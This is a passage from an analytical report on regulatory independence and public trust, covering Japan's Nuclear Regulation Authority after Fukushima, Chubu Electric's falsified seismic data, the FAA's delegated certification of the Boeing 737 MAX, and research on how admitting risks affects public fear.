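Weak rules alone would not prove capture, since a regulator may lack money or expertise. Asking companies to draft the case for exempting themselves is much stronger evidence. But capture was only part of the problem, because even an independent regulator would have struggled to act on information it did not have. In 2008 TEPCO's engineers estimated that a tsunami at the site could reach 15.7 metres, and the company did not give NISA this figure until 7 March 2011, four days before the accident.

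The commission wanted the regulators to change in substance and not as a formality, but the Diet had passed the law creating a new regulator about two weeks before the commission reported.

### The design of the new regulator

The Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA) opened in September 2012. The government had first proposed an agency under the environment minister, but opposition parties insisted on a more independent body. The NRA is administratively attached to the environment ministry, but no minister can direct its safety decisions. Five commissioners run it, and the prime minister appoints them for five-year terms with the Diet's consent.

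The law was also meant to change staff incentives. An official who expects to return to the industry ministry has a reason not to upset it, so the law barred NRA staff, in principle, from transferring to bodies that promote nuclear power. But the rule allowed exceptions for the first five years, and the NRA later read it as covering only jobs connected with promoting nuclear power, so staff could still move to other parts of the ministry. The rule also did not stop ministry officials from moving to the NRA. Most of the first staff came from NISA, and by July 2022 former industry ministry officials held the top three posts in the NRA's secretariat.

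The commissioners meet in public and stream their meetings online. Most of the technical meetings are streamed too, so anyone can watch staff question a power company's engineers about their estimates. Discussions outside these meetings are harder to see. In December 2022 campaigners published a leaked document about contacts between the secretariat and the industry ministry over letting reactors run for longer. The secretariat then confirmed that officials had met seven times before the commissioners took up the subject in public.

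### What the NRA did with its powers

The NRA's new standards took effect in July 2013. Owners had to reassess earthquakes and tsunamis, add backup power and cooling, and prepare for a melted core. They also had to build a separate facility from which staff could control a reactor after a terrorist attack. The NRA could force existing reactors to meet new standards, a power the regulator did not have under the old law. No reactor could restart until it had passed the NRA's review.

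These are some of the NRA's main interventions:

| Reactor | What the NRA did | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| **Monju** | In 2015 told the government to find another operator, after thousands of missed equipment checks | The government decided in 2016 to scrap it |
| **Sendai 1** | Refused to extend the deadline for the anti-terrorism facility | Closed for eight months in 2020 |
| **Kashiwazaki-Kariwa 6 and 7** | Barred TEPCO from moving fuel from 2021 to 2023 because of security failures | Unit 6 restarted in 2026, unit 7 has not |
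| **Tsuruga 2** | Refused approval in 2024, because the owner could not rule out an active fault under the reactor | Still closed |
| **Tomari 3** | Approved it in July 2025, 12 years after the application | Not yet restarted |
| **Hamaoka 3 and 4** | Stopped its review over falsified earthquake data | The owner withdrew its applications in September 2026 |

Tsuruga 2 was the first reactor that the NRA formally refused under the new standards, but far more reactors have closed because of delay and cost. Japan had 54 reactors before the accident, and 15 had restarted by September 2026, according to World Nuclear News' *Chubu withdraws restart applications for Hamaoka units* (2026). More than 20 are being dismantled, including all ten in Fukushima prefecture, and several owners chose to close old reactors instead of paying for the upgrades.

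Critics can point to signs that the NRA has softened. In 2014 the government did not reappoint Kunihiko Shimazaki, a seismologist whom the power companies considered strict, and one of the new commissioners had received money from the nuclear industry. In 2023 the commissioners voted four to one for a new system of checks that would let some reactors run for more than 60 years. Akira Ishiwatari, the geologist who voted against it, said that no new scientific finding justified the change and that it did not improve safety.

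The NRA is trying to make its reviews more efficient by concentrating on the equipment that matters most for safety, and has been asking the companies for their views. Shimbun Akahata (2026), the Communist Party's newspaper, reported that one of the party's lawmakers called this deregulation at the industry's request. The party opposes nuclear power, but given NISA's history the complaint deserves an answer. One answer is that outside experts recommended the same approach. A 23-person team organised by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) reviewed the NRA for two weeks in early 2026. According to the Nuclear Regulation Authority (2026), the team praised its transparent decisions and advised it to match its effort more closely to the risk. But the IAEA exists partly to promote nuclear energy, so its praise may do little to win over people who distrust the industry.

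### Courts and governors

Besides relying on the NRA, residents can ask a court to stop a reactor, and since 2011 some judges have done so. In March 2016 a court in Otsu issued Japan's first order to shut down a working reactor, at Takahama, although the NRA had approved it. A higher court lifted the order a year later. The Hiroshima High Court twice stopped a reactor at Ikata, in 2017 and 2020, and later reversed itself both times.

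Although most of these orders did not last, the cases exposed gaps in the NRA's work. In December 2020 a court in Osaka cancelled the NRA's approval of two reactors at Ohi because the agency had not properly considered whether earthquakes might be stronger than the average estimate. The government appealed. In March 2021 a court in Mito blocked the Tokai 2 reactor because local authorities had no workable plan to evacuate the more than 900,000 people living within 30 kilometres. The NRA writes guidelines for nuclear emergencies but does not approve evacuation plans as a condition of restart, so a reactor can pass its review even if nearby residents could not evacuate.

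The other check is local agreement. No law gives a governor or mayor a veto over a restart, but power companies have safety agreements with local governments, and by custom they wait until the prefecture and the host town or village agree. The custom has been strong enough that companies have left approved reactors idle for years. It gives local people a say over a plant that already exists, whereas communities asked to host a nuclear waste site can refuse before anyone builds it.

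The custom of seeking local consent usually leaves out neighbouring towns, although they have had to prepare evacuation plans since the accident. At Tokai 2, the owner agreed in 2018 to seek the consent of five nearby cities as well as the host village. Most companies have not done the same, perhaps because each additional mayor could refuse.

### Kashiwazaki-Kariwa

The Kashiwazaki-Kariwa plant in Niigata prefecture, the largest in the world by capacity, shows how these checks work together. TEPCO owns the plant and supplies its electricity mainly to the Tokyo region, while Niigata carries much of the risk. Residents had reasons to distrust TEPCO even before Fukushima. In 2002 the company admitted falsifying inspection records at its nuclear plants, and in 2007 an earthquake stronger than Kashiwazaki-Kariwa's designers had allowed for caused a fire and small radioactive leaks there.

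The NRA approved units 6 and 7 of TEPCO's Kashiwazaki-Kariwa plant in December 2017. Niigata's governors would not consider a restart until the prefecture had finished its own studies of the Fukushima accident, its health effects and evacuation plans, which it did in 2023. In 2020, while TEPCO was still under national scrutiny over Fukushima, an employee used a colleague's pass to enter the control room. The company had also left broken intruder detectors without adequate replacements. The NRA barred TEPCO from moving fuel at the plant in April 2021, which made a restart impossible, and lifted the ban in December 2023.

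The decision then passed to Governor Hideyo Hanazumi. About 143,000 people signed a petition for a referendum, but the prefectural assembly rejected it in April 2025. That October, TEPCO offered the prefecture 100 billion yen, about $650 million, for the local economy and safety. In a survey by the prefecture, about 60% of residents did not think the conditions for a restart were in place, and nearly 70% were worried about TEPCO running the plant.

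The second question may have slightly exaggerated the worry, because it asked people whether they agreed that TEPCO's operation was worrying, and some people tend to agree with whatever an interviewer says. But most residents also rejected the favourable statement that the conditions were in place, so the wording does not explain the result. Hanazumi noted that people who knew more about the safety measures were more positive about restarting, and hoped that more information would persuade others. But people who already supported the plant may have paid more attention to the measures.

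Hanazumi gave his approval in November 2025, and the assembly backed him in December. TEPCO started unit 6 on 21 January 2026, stopped it within days after a control rod alarm, and restarted it in February. Paraskova (2026), in *Japan’s Nuclear Revival Hits a Snag as TEPCO Delays Reactor Restart*, reported in November that TEPCO had delayed the restart of a second reactor. According to Haberler (2026), unit 7 will be more than a year late because TEPCO is behind schedule in building its anti-terrorism facility.

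Governor Hanazumi could have withheld the prefecture's consent, and earlier governors had delayed the restart for years. But he and the assembly agreed to the restart soon after most residents had told the prefecture that the conditions for it were not in place. The NRA had approved the reactors eight years earlier, but its approval had not persuaded most people in Niigata to accept TEPCO as the operator.

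### The falsified earthquake data at Hamaoka

On 5 January 2026, about two weeks before unit 6 started, another company, Chubu Electric Power, admitted deceiving the NRA. Chubu owns the Hamaoka plant, on a coast where seismologists expect a very large earthquake. The government asked Chubu to close the plant in 2011, and the company applied in 2014 and 2015 to restart units 3 and 4.

The deception concerned the standard ground motion, the strongest shaking a plant must be able to withstand. A low figure makes it easier and cheaper to show that a reactor is safe. Chubu told the NRA that it had simulated 20 sets of earthquake waves under different conditions and used the one closest to the average. According to Xinhua's *Investigation confirms data fraud by Japanese nuclear plant operator* (2026), staff had first picked the wave they wanted, then chosen 19 others that made it look average.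 Nuclear Engineering International reported that staff had a contractor select favourable data from more than 1,000 results, and in some cases from nearly 30,000.

Anyone who saw only the final 20 waves would have found nothing wrong with the average. The NRA broadly accepted Chubu's estimate in September 2023. It learned of the deception only because someone contacted its whistleblowing service in February 2025.

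According to the Nuclear Regulation Authority's (NRA) published account, its staff interviewed the informant and began questioning Chubu in May 2025. On 18 December the company told them that its own inquiry had also confirmed misconduct. The NRA suspended its review that month, and at a public meeting on 7 January its chairman, Shinsuke Yamanaka, called the company's conduct "fabrication of critical inspection data" (Free Malaysia Today's *Japan stops Chubu Electric’s nuclear review due to flawed seismic data* (2026)). A week later the commissioners ordered a formal investigation and stopped work on Chubu's other Hamaoka applications, except those that would reduce a risk or meet a security or treaty need. The NRA's order of 14 January 2026 gave Chubu until the end of March to set out the facts, and required it to report the root causes and look for similar cases in the same applications.

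Jiji Press' *Chubu Electric Continued N-Plant Data Fraud during Probe* (2026) reported that the company continued to falsify data after May 2025 despite being questioned, affecting 69 of the 225 sets under investigation. The NRA's inspectors also found that Chubu had kept almost no records of how it set the standard ground motion.

In September, a panel of outside lawyers hired by Chubu reported that it had found improper practices in at least 208 of the 225 assessments, and concluded that the falsification had begun by about 2012. Senior managers had dismissed warnings from whistleblowers in 2019 and 2021. The panel did not directly link the president or the chairman to the fraud, but found that top management had made an early restart a key target and harshly reprimanded the team responsible for the permit. CNIC, a Japanese group that opposes nuclear power, had questioned the neutrality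 of one panel member, who had represented the government in nuclear lawsuits and later represented TEPCO. Bias in Chubu's favour seems unlikely to have changed the main conclusion, because the panel's findings were so severe.

Chubu's president and chairman resigned, and the company withdrew both applications before the NRA had decided whether to reject them. It still intends to reapply. In November the industry ministry ordered Chubu to reform, and the company replied with 36 measures. According to Nihon Jiji Shimbun (2026), a Japanese news site, outside experts will try to reproduce the company's future earthquake calculations and check whether it has chosen representative waves properly. Staff can also now report wrongdoing to a committee independent of the executives.

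The NRA responded much more firmly than NISA had in the years before Fukushima. It acted on an outside tip, used its legal powers and discussed the case publicly, and the company lost the chance to restart for years. But the NRA had reviewed the applications for about a decade without detecting the fraud. Its staff apparently checked whether Chubu's method was sound but had no way of knowing that Chubu was not using it. Yasutomo Suzuki, the governor of the prefecture where Hamaoka stands, asked the NRA's secretariat to overhaul its reviews as well as supervise the company. The NRA has said it will consider improvements, and WISE International (2026), an anti-nuclear group, reported that the regulator had begun to check other operators for similar misconduct.

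The NRA also kept the tip from the public for almost 11 months. Secrecy protected the informant and gave investigators time to gather evidence, so some delay was reasonable. But for most of that time, residents near Hamaoka could not know that the regulator had reason to doubt an estimate it had accepted.

### Trust or energy prices?

Trust fell steeply after the accident. The public relations firm Edelman found that trust in Japan's energy companies dropped from 75% to 29% between its 2011 and 2012 surveys, and trust in the government dropped from 51% to 25%. The surveys covered only well-off, educated people, and they predate the NRA.

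Pollsters have asked about restarts much more regularly than about trust in the regulator. In February 2022, 38% of people polled by the *Asahi Shimbun*, a national newspaper, supported restarting idle reactors and 47% opposed it. A year later, 51% were in favour and 42% against, the first time since the accident that supporters had outnumbered opponents in its poll. However, the results depend partly on the answers offered. In surveys by the Japan Atomic Energy Relations Organization, which provides public information about nuclear power, people can answer that Japan should use it for now but gradually give it up. Roughly four in ten chose this answer in the early 2020s, more than any other. Someone who chose it could also support a restart in the *Asahi* poll without much faith in the industry or its regulator.

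The timing of the rise in support fits higher energy prices better than it fits trust earned by the NRA through years of visible strictness. Between the two *Asahi* polls, Russia invaded Ukraine, fuel became much more expensive and the government announced that it would use more nuclear power. Nothing comparable happened at the NRA. In 2026 fuel costs rose again because of conflict in the Middle East, and ABC News' *Japanese utility execs resign over falsified quake safety data for 2 nuclear reactors* (2026) reported that acceptance of nuclear power had gradually grown as a result, while the government of Sanae Takaichi sped up restarts.

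Prices cannot fully explain the change in opinion. Japan also paid heavily for imported fuel in 2013 and 2014, when nearly all its reactors were closed and household electricity bills were rising, yet most people still opposed restarts. By 2022 the Fukushima accident was more distant, and ten reactors had restarted under the new rules without a serious accident. Even if higher bills changed people's minds, the stricter rules may have made them more willing to accept the risk. The polls cannot separate these effects, and no survey series compares trust in NISA with trust in the NRA.

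The NRA has probably done more to make restarts politically possible than to restore trust. Ministers can say they will restart only reactors that an independent body has approved, which they could not credibly have said when NISA was the regulator. But that argument has not removed public distrust of the companies, as TEPCO found in Niigata. The NRA has a formal goal of increasing public trust. Its annual report describes meetings with local government representatives from the areas around two plants, and a discussion between its chairman and students at a high school in Fukushima prefecture, but includes no measure of whether trust has risen.

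## The Boeing 737 MAX and letting a manufacturer check its own product

Chubu could deceive Japan's regulator because the company did the earthquake calculations and the regulator saw only the results. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) relies even more on the companies it regulates, because it lets some of their employees decide on its behalf whether an aircraft meets the rules. This practice, called delegated certification, was routine during decades in which flying became much safer. It also failed to keep dangerous software off the Boeing 737 MAX, and 346 people died in two crashes.

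### How delegated certification works

The FAA approves aircraft in two stages. It issues a type certificate for the design, and each plane built then needs its own airworthiness certificate. The FAA can delegate work at either stage.

For a new design, the FAA first decides which safety rules apply. The manufacturer then writes certification plans explaining how it will show that each system meets those rules. The FAA chooses which plans and findings to review itself and which to leave to the manufacturer's authorised staff. Those employees check the analyses and test results and sign off on them as an FAA engineer would. The FAA audits their work and issues the type certificate.

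Boeing's authorised staff belong to a unit that the FAA (2026) describes as "an independent group within the company that represents the FAA". Boeing pays the unit's engineers, but they may have to tell the company that its design has failed.

Most aviation authorities delegate to some extent, and the FAA does so largely because it is short of experts. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, an international team, examined the MAX after the crashes. According to its report, *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), Boeing's unit had about 1,500 people, while the FAA office that oversaw it had 45, of whom 24 were engineers. They had to cover five families of airliner, and some were new to the job. The people building a new system usually know the most about it, which is also one reason frontier AI developers do much of their own model testing.

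The FAA at first let Boeing's unit accept about 40% of the certification plans for the MAX, and it handed over more as the project went on. The international team noted that letting a company accept such plans did not seem to be common FAA practice.

### How MCAS became more powerful

The MAX is the fourth generation of a plane that the FAA first certified in 1967. Under the FAA's rules for changed products, a manufacturer can update an old design without bringing every part up to the latest standards. Boeing was in a hurry to compete with a new Airbus and wanted airlines to be able to move their 737 pilots to the MAX without simulator training.

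The MAX had larger engines in a different position, which made its nose tend to rise in some conditions. To counter this, Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that automatically pushes the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, a small wing at the tail.

Boeing designed MCAS for steep turns at high speed, which airline pilots rarely make. It switched on only when there was both a high angle between the wing and the oncoming air and strong g-forces. Test flights showed that the plane also handled poorly at low speed, close to a stall. In March 2016 Boeing's managers approved a stronger version for those conditions. A plane near a stall does not produce strong g-forces, so the engineers dropped that requirement. A single angle sensor could now set off the software. MCAS could also move the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees at a time instead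 of 0.6, and do so repeatedly. If the sensor failed, MCAS could push a normally flying plane towards the ground.

Several of Boeing's authorised staff had information that might have led the FAA to look harder. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *Final Committee Report*, published in September 2020, describes these cases:

| When | What Boeing's authorised staff knew | What happened |
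|---|---|---|
| **2012** | A Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly, and found the result "catastrophic" | The committee found no evidence that any of the four who knew told the FAA |
| **2013** | Colleagues planned to present MCAS as part of an older system, to avoid extra certification work and pilot training | One of the authorised staff agreed to the plan |
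| **2015** | One of them asked whether the failure of a single sensor could set off MCAS | Boeing kept the single sensor |
| **2016** | One of them raised concerns about repeated activation and faulty sensor readings | Colleagues discounted the concerns, and the FAA did not hear of them |

Federal guidance assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds. Boeing had no legal duty to share the simulator result, and the committee accepted that not all of these omissions broke FAA rules.

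Hours after the managers approved the stronger MCAS, Boeing asked the FAA to let it remove all mention of the software from the pilots' manual. The FAA officials who agreed did not learn of the redesign until after the first crash. The committee could not establish whether Boeing had coordinated the approval and the request. In a settlement with federal prosecutors in January 2021, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS. Prosecutors charged only one of the two, and a jury later acquitted him.

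Deception explains only part of the failure. Boeing's chief project engineer told the committee that when he approved the redesign, he did not know that MCAS relied on one sensor or could activate repeatedly. The FAA first kept the review of the MCAS safety documents for itself, then delegated it to Boeing. AIN's *IG Report Says Boeing Withheld Max Data from FAA* (2020) describes Boeing's failure to submit certification documents on the stronger version of MCAS. But some FAA flight-test staff knew that MCAS had a wider role, as Insurance Journal (2020) reported, and the knowledge did not reach the colleagues who needed it.

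### The two crashes

On 28 October 2018, a Lion Air MAX in Indonesia flew with a newly fitted second-hand sensor that gave false readings, and MCAS kept pushing the nose down. A third pilot, who happened to be riding in the cockpit, recognised the problem and told the crew to cut the power to the stabiliser. They landed safely, but the captain did not record this step in the maintenance log. The next morning a different crew took off in the same plane. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times before the plane hit the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

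The FAA ordered airlines to give pilots instructions for this kind of failure, and Boeing told them about MCAS for the first time. In December, an FAA analysis estimated that the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if nobody fixed the software. The FAA believed the instructions would keep passengers safe while Boeing worked on a fix, so it let the MAX keep flying. The Transportation Department's inspector general later found that the FAA's actions were consistent with its usual way of assessing risk after an accident, according to HSToday, but this does not show that the method was sound.

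On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed six minutes after take-off, killing all 157 people on board. A sensor had failed and MCAS had activated four times.

A design is bad if it is safe only when startled pilots quickly diagnose a system nobody has told them about. Some commentators instead blamed the airlines and their pilots. Lion Air did have a poor safety record, and the crew on 28 October had shown that pilots could recover. But that crew had an extra pilot with nothing else to do, and both captains who died had more than 5,000 hours on 737s.

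### What the investigations found

The FAA itself asked for the international review, called the Joint Authorities Technical Review. Christopher Hart, a former head of the US accident investigation board, chaired a team from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities. The team found that Boeing had scattered its description of MCAS across several documents and had not updated its certification plans when the software gained its low-speed role. An FAA engineer who read everything Boeing submitted would still have missed key details. The team believed that Boeing would probably have made the design safer if the FAA had been more involved.

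It took the view that extensive delegation does not compromise safety if the regulator stays engaged and supervises properly. But in this case the FAA had too few experienced engineers and knew too little about MCAS to judge Boeing's work independently. Boeing's procedures also discouraged its authorised staff from talking to the FAA, by requiring them to try to settle questions inside the company first and to give their unit a summary of any conversation with the regulator.

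The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure was harsher. After an 18-month investigation in which it collected about 600,000 pages of records, it concluded that the system created inherent conflicts of interest and that regulatory capture had led to the FAA's weak oversight. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the authorised staff who replied said they had felt undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. In a draft FAA survey from 2020, 49% of the safety employees who replied did not believe that safety concerns would be addressed.

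Democratic staff wrote the committee's report, and in its clearest example of capture, FAA managers overruled their own engineers about lightning protection on a different plane, the 787. The surveys also exclude people who did not reply. But the international team, which had no stake in American party politics, also found signs of undue pressure. Most of Boeing's authorised staff did not report any pressure, but this offers little reassurance because a single engineer may be the only person able to warn the regulator.

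The Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General reported in 2021 that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established certification process. Even so, the FAA misunderstood MCAS until after the first crash. This is worse than finding that someone broke the rules, because stricter enforcement of the same rules would not have fixed the problem.

### Foreign regulators stop relying on the FAA

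Other countries' regulators had long relied heavily on the FAA's approval of American planes, and the FAA relied on their approvals in return. After the second crash, several grounded the MAX before the FAA did. China and Indonesia grounded it on 11 March 2019, and Europe and India followed the next day, according to AirInsight. Canada grounded it on 13 March, and the FAA did so later that day.

Canada had already begun to act on its own. Transport Canada's *Leading to the return to service of the Boeing 737 MAX aircraft* (2020) records that after the Lion Air crash, the department was the only regulator to require new procedures and extra crew training on top of the FAA's order. In June 2019 it sent the FAA a list of concerns about letting the plane fly again, and other regulators later adopted the list.

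Boeing rewrote MCAS so that it compares both sensors, activates only once for each event and cannot overpower the pilots. In September 2020, American, Canadian, Brazilian and European officials met in London to review the proposed pilot training together, Good Morning America reported. The FAA let the MAX fly again that November, after 20 months. Canada and the European Union finished their own reviews two months later, and China did not approve the plane until December 2021.

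The independent reviews led to changes that the FAA had not required. Canada and the EU let pilots disable the stick shaker, a stall warning that rattles the controls, if it goes off falsely. The European regulator also got Boeing to agree to develop another source of angle data, so that the plane would no longer depend on only two sensors, which might disagree.

Unlike most of the public, these foreign regulators had their own engineers and could keep the plane out of their airspace, so they did not have to rely on the FAA's judgment. Their checks repeated some of the FAA's work, and a small country may not have the staff to do the same. But a second opinion was worth a two-month delay, since the plane had already crashed twice.

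A second regulator's review only helps if someone acts on it. Before the MAX entered service, the European regulator recommended that Boeing submit its analysis of how single and multiple failures would affect the whole aircraft, but Boeing kept the analysis as an internal document.

### The 2020 reform law

Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. It kept delegated certification but tried to correct the failures the investigations had found.

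Manufacturers must now tell the FAA about safety-critical features, including any system that can change a plane's flight path without a pilot's command. They must explain how such a system works and how it might fail, and keep the information up to date. Boeing had no such duty when its test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond. The FAA also has to check a company's assumptions about how pilots will react before it delegates findings on a critical design feature.

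The law also gives authorised staff more protection. The FAA must approve new members of a company's unit and give them an adviser at the agency. Members can contact the FAA directly, and a manager who interferes with their work can face a fine.

Congress also required an expert panel to review companies that certify their own airliners. The panel made 53 recommendations in February 2024, 44 of them to Boeing, and the FAA accepted them all (FAA's *Review Panel’s Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations* (2024)). The panel thought Boeing had made its certification unit more independent, but managers could still retaliate against people in the unit, for example through their pay.

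The law also barred the FAA from certifying any airliner after December 2022 without a modern system for alerting the crew. Boeing had not finished two new versions of the MAX, the 7 and the 10, and neither had such a system. Congress waived the deadline for both, but in return it required Boeing to add the extra angle data and a way to silence false warnings to the whole MAX fleet. Ryan (2026) reported in *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10* that the FAA certified the MAX 10 on 20 October 2026, which triggered those requirements. Airlines have three years to modify their existing planes, so changes that foreign regulators asked for after the crashes should reach every MAX by late 2029.

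### The door plug and the return of delegation

On 5 January 2024 a panel blew out of the side of an Alaska Airlines MAX 9 shortly after takeoff from Portland, Oregon. The panel, called a door plug, covered an opening for an exit that the airline did not need. Nobody died. Investigators found that four bolts were missing. Workers at Boeing's factory had removed the plug so that others could repair some rivets, and nobody had recorded the removal or made sure the bolts were put back.

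The FAA's own inspectors, rather than Boeing's authorised staff, had signed the plane's final certificate, because the FAA had taken back that task for every MAX in 2019. But the bolts were out of sight behind the cabin wall, and an inspector who sees a finished plane depends on the factory's records. Taking a check away from the manufacturer does not help much if the check comes too late to find the fault.

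The FAA responded by limiting how many MAX planes Boeing could build, and put more inspectors in the factories. In September 2025 it sought $3.1 million in fines over alleged violations that included the blowout (FOX 13 Seattle's *FAA restores Boeing's ability to certify Max jets*). It also alleged that a Boeing employee had pressed one of the authorised staff to approve a MAX that did not meet the standards, so that the company could deliver it on time. This was the kind of pressure that the 2020 law had tried to stop. Later that month, the FAA began to return the final certificates to Boeing:

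| Period | Who issued each MAX's final certificate | Monthly limit on MAX production |
|---|---|---|
| **Before 2019** | Boeing | None |
| **2019 to September 2025** | The FAA | 38, from January 2024 |
| **September 2025 to July 2026** | Boeing and the FAA in alternate weeks | Raised to 42 in 2025 |
| **From 20 July 2026** | Boeing | 47 by summer 2026 |

Boeing and FAA inspectors issued the certificates in alternating weeks, and the FAA said that over eight months it had seen similar production quality in both sets of weeks. This was a sensible trial because it let the agency compare Boeing's work with its own before giving up control. But Boeing's staff knew that the FAA was comparing them, and production was under unusual scrutiny. The trial also tested only the final check on finished planes, so it could not show whether an engineer would report an awkward fact about a new design.

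FAA head Bryan Bedford told Reuters that the aim was not to soften the rules but "to be more collaborative in the decision-making process" (Shepardson (2026), in *FAA restores Boeing authority to certify 737 MAX, 787 planes*). Given the history, some people will take that as a warning. The FAA says its inspectors can now spend more time finding problems earlier in production, where they might have caught the missing bolts.

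The FAA never withdrew Boeing's general authority to act on its behalf, and renewed it for three years in May 2025. But it has kept more of the work of checking designs for itself. For the MAX 7, which it certified in August 2026 after a review of almost a decade, the FAA (2026) says it carried out or directly reviewed significant work on flight controls, safety assessments and how pilots would respond. It also required Boeing to redesign an anti-ice system that could overheat and weaken the structure around the engine.

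### When can a manufacturer check its own product?

The best argument for delegation is the safety record. When the Joint Authorities Technical Review team reported in 2019, airliners worldwide had averaged one fatal crash for every 2.5 to 3 million flights over five years, and American airlines had lost one passenger in more than ten years. A special committee appointed by the Secretary of Transportation defended the system in a January 2020 review listed in the FAA's *737 MAX Timeline* (2022). Delegation also saves time and draws on far more expertise than the FAA could hire.

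The record does not show how much of this safety came from delegation, because engines, pilot training and air traffic control improved over the same years, and airlines learned from each other's accidents. Still, flying has been very safe with delegation on a large scale, so ending delegation altogether would be hard to justify.

The main argument against delegation is that an employee's duty to the public then conflicts with the employer's deadlines. That conflict matters less when the work is familiar. If an engineer checks a standard part against a settled rule, another engineer can repeat the check, and years of service will expose a mistake. With MCAS, Boeing's staff had to judge whether a system was new, how it might fail and what a frightened pilot would do. Each honest answer might have cost the company money, and the FAA did not know enough to ask the questions itself.

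A regulator can therefore delegate routine checks fairly safely if it audits them and protects the people who make them. Its own experts need to check new and critical systems, and check them again whenever the manufacturer changes one. But the regulator usually relies on the manufacturer to tell it what is new. The 2020 law makes it riskier for a company to hide such a change, but the FAA still needs engineers who can recognise one that the company has played down. The FAA's rules for updating old designs also still need work. Two of the inspector general's 14 recommendations from 2021 remained open in mid-2026, including one to revise the changed-product rule so that it deals properly with new technology in old aircraft.

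## What happens when officials admit a risk: vaccines and mobile phones

Officials who play down a risk often do so because they fear that people will overreact, as British ministers feared over BSE. This motive is more public-spirited than that of Boeing, which left MCAS out of the pilots' manual partly to avoid the cost of extra training. The fear is also reasonable, because if a health agency says that a vaccine occasionally causes blood clots, some people will refuse it and may die of the disease. Researchers have measured how people respond to such admissions, first with mobile phones, which nobody had shown to be harmful, and later with COVID-19 vaccines, which had caused a few deaths.

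### The Stewart report

In 1999 the British government asked an independent group to examine whether mobile phones and their masts damaged health. Sir William Stewart, a biologist and former government chief scientific adviser, led the group. Britain had about 25 million mobile phones by then, and the government had a financial interest in the answer. The Independent's *Mobile phones 'may be a risk to children's health'* reported that the findings leaked about a week after ministers raised some £22 billion by auctioning licences to phone companies.

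In *Mobile Phones and Health* (2000), the Independent Expert Group on Mobile Phones concluded that, on the balance of evidence, radiation below existing limits did not harm the general population. But there was little research on phones specifically, and some studies suggested that radiation below those limits might have subtle biological effects, though these would not necessarily cause illness. The group therefore said it could not call the technology totally safe. It recommended a precautionary approach, which means limiting a possible harm before anyone has shown that it occurs.

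Some of the group's advice would reduce exposure. It wanted Britain to adopt the international limits for the public, which were about five times stricter than those for workers, although it noted that nobody had given detailed scientific evidence for the extra margin. It also advised parents to discourage unnecessary phone use by children.

Other measures would give people information or a say in where masts went. The group called it unacceptable that companies could put up masts of up to 15 metres in residential areas without a full planning application. Typical exposure near a mast was hundreds or thousands of times below the limits, and a phone held to the head gave a much larger dose. But no independent body checked the masts, so the group proposed audits. It also accepted that a badly placed mast could harm people's well-being through worry, even if its radiation was harmless.

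The government accepted most of the advice, according to a slide in OSHA's *UK Stewart Commission* (2002). The public health minister, Yvette Cooper, told the BBC that, as a parent, she thought it sensible to be more cautious about children's health. Kenneth Foster, an American bioengineer, objected that the group had not weighed the costs and benefits of its precautions and that its health advice was inconsistent. In 2005 Stewart went further and advised against phones for children under eight, as The Independent's *No child under eight should have a mobile, says inquiry* reported. He admitted that some of the studies behind his concern were weak and might never be confirmed. A 2024 review for the World Health Organization found no link between mobile phones and brain cancer.

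### Do precautions reassure people or worry them?

A precaution could reassure people that someone is looking after them, or worry them by suggesting that there is something to fear. Wiedemann and Schütz tested this in *The Precautionary Principle and Risk Perception* (2005) with 246 people in Austria, mostly young. Everyone read that an international commission considered the existing exposure limits adequate. Some also read about a precaution, such as keeping masts away from schools or tightening the limits tenfold, as Switzerland had done. People who read about a precaution reported feeling more threatened than those who did not. The effect was small, accounting for about 5% of the variation in threat ratings.

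In a second experiment, some of the 84 participants read, as the precaution, that many local authorities wanted residents to have a say in where masts went. They had less trust that the public's health was protected, though they did not feel significantly more threatened. Wiedemann and Schütz took this as evidence against the hope that public participation builds trust. But these people only read a sentence about public participation. The sentence also suggested that local authorities disagreed with the international commission, which might itself have lowered trust.

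The researchers also told half the participants in each experiment that some scientists doubted that current protection was sufficient. This had no detectable effect on fear or trust. The experiments therefore give more reason to worry about announcing precautions than about admitting uncertainty, though the second experiment was too small to rule out a modest effect of either.

Later studies mostly found that precautions increased worry. *Does precautionary information about electromagnetic fields trigger nocebo responses?* (2018) cites eight papers with this result. It also mentions a study in which brochures about phone radiation raised concern whether or not they recommended precautions, so bringing up the subject may be enough to worry people.

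Most of these studies used students or other volunteers who were easy to recruit. Boehmert, Wiedemann and Croft (2016), in *Improving Precautionary Communication in the EMF Field?*, recruited 1,717 Australians to match the population by age, sex and region, and could not replicate the effect. Advice to use a headset or a landline did not lead people to rate phones as more dangerous, compared with reading only that the limits were safe or reading nothing. The researchers suggest that the effect may exist only among students. They also asked about the danger of talking on a phone, whereas earlier studies asked about phones in general.

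The same experiment tested two ways to improve the message. People in earlier focus groups had found it "quite contradictory" for officials to report no evidence of risk and then recommend caution. Boehmert and colleagues therefore told some participants that the advice was only for people who were already concerned, but this made no difference. Other participants read why the precautions work, for example that exposure falls steeply as the phone moves away from the head. Having learned that distance matters, they sensibly rated calls without precautions as more dangerous, by about a third of a standard deviation, but they did not rate calls with precautions as any safer.

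An agency that takes precautions mainly to calm people will probably fail, since precautions did not reduce fear in any of these experiments. But the increases in worry were small and may not apply to the wider public. The Stewart group's advice had better reasons behind it: it might prevent harm, and it gave people a choice. The experiments measured reactions to a few sentences, so they cannot show whether publishing mast audits for years would build trust.

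### The pause in the Johnson & Johnson vaccine

On 13 April 2021, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the Food and Drug Administration recommended pausing the use of Johnson & Johnson's COVID-19 vaccine. Six of the nearly seven million people vaccinated, all women, had developed a rare and dangerous type of blood clot. The agencies lifted the pause ten days later and added a warning. Critics said the agencies had frightened people away from vaccination during a pandemic.

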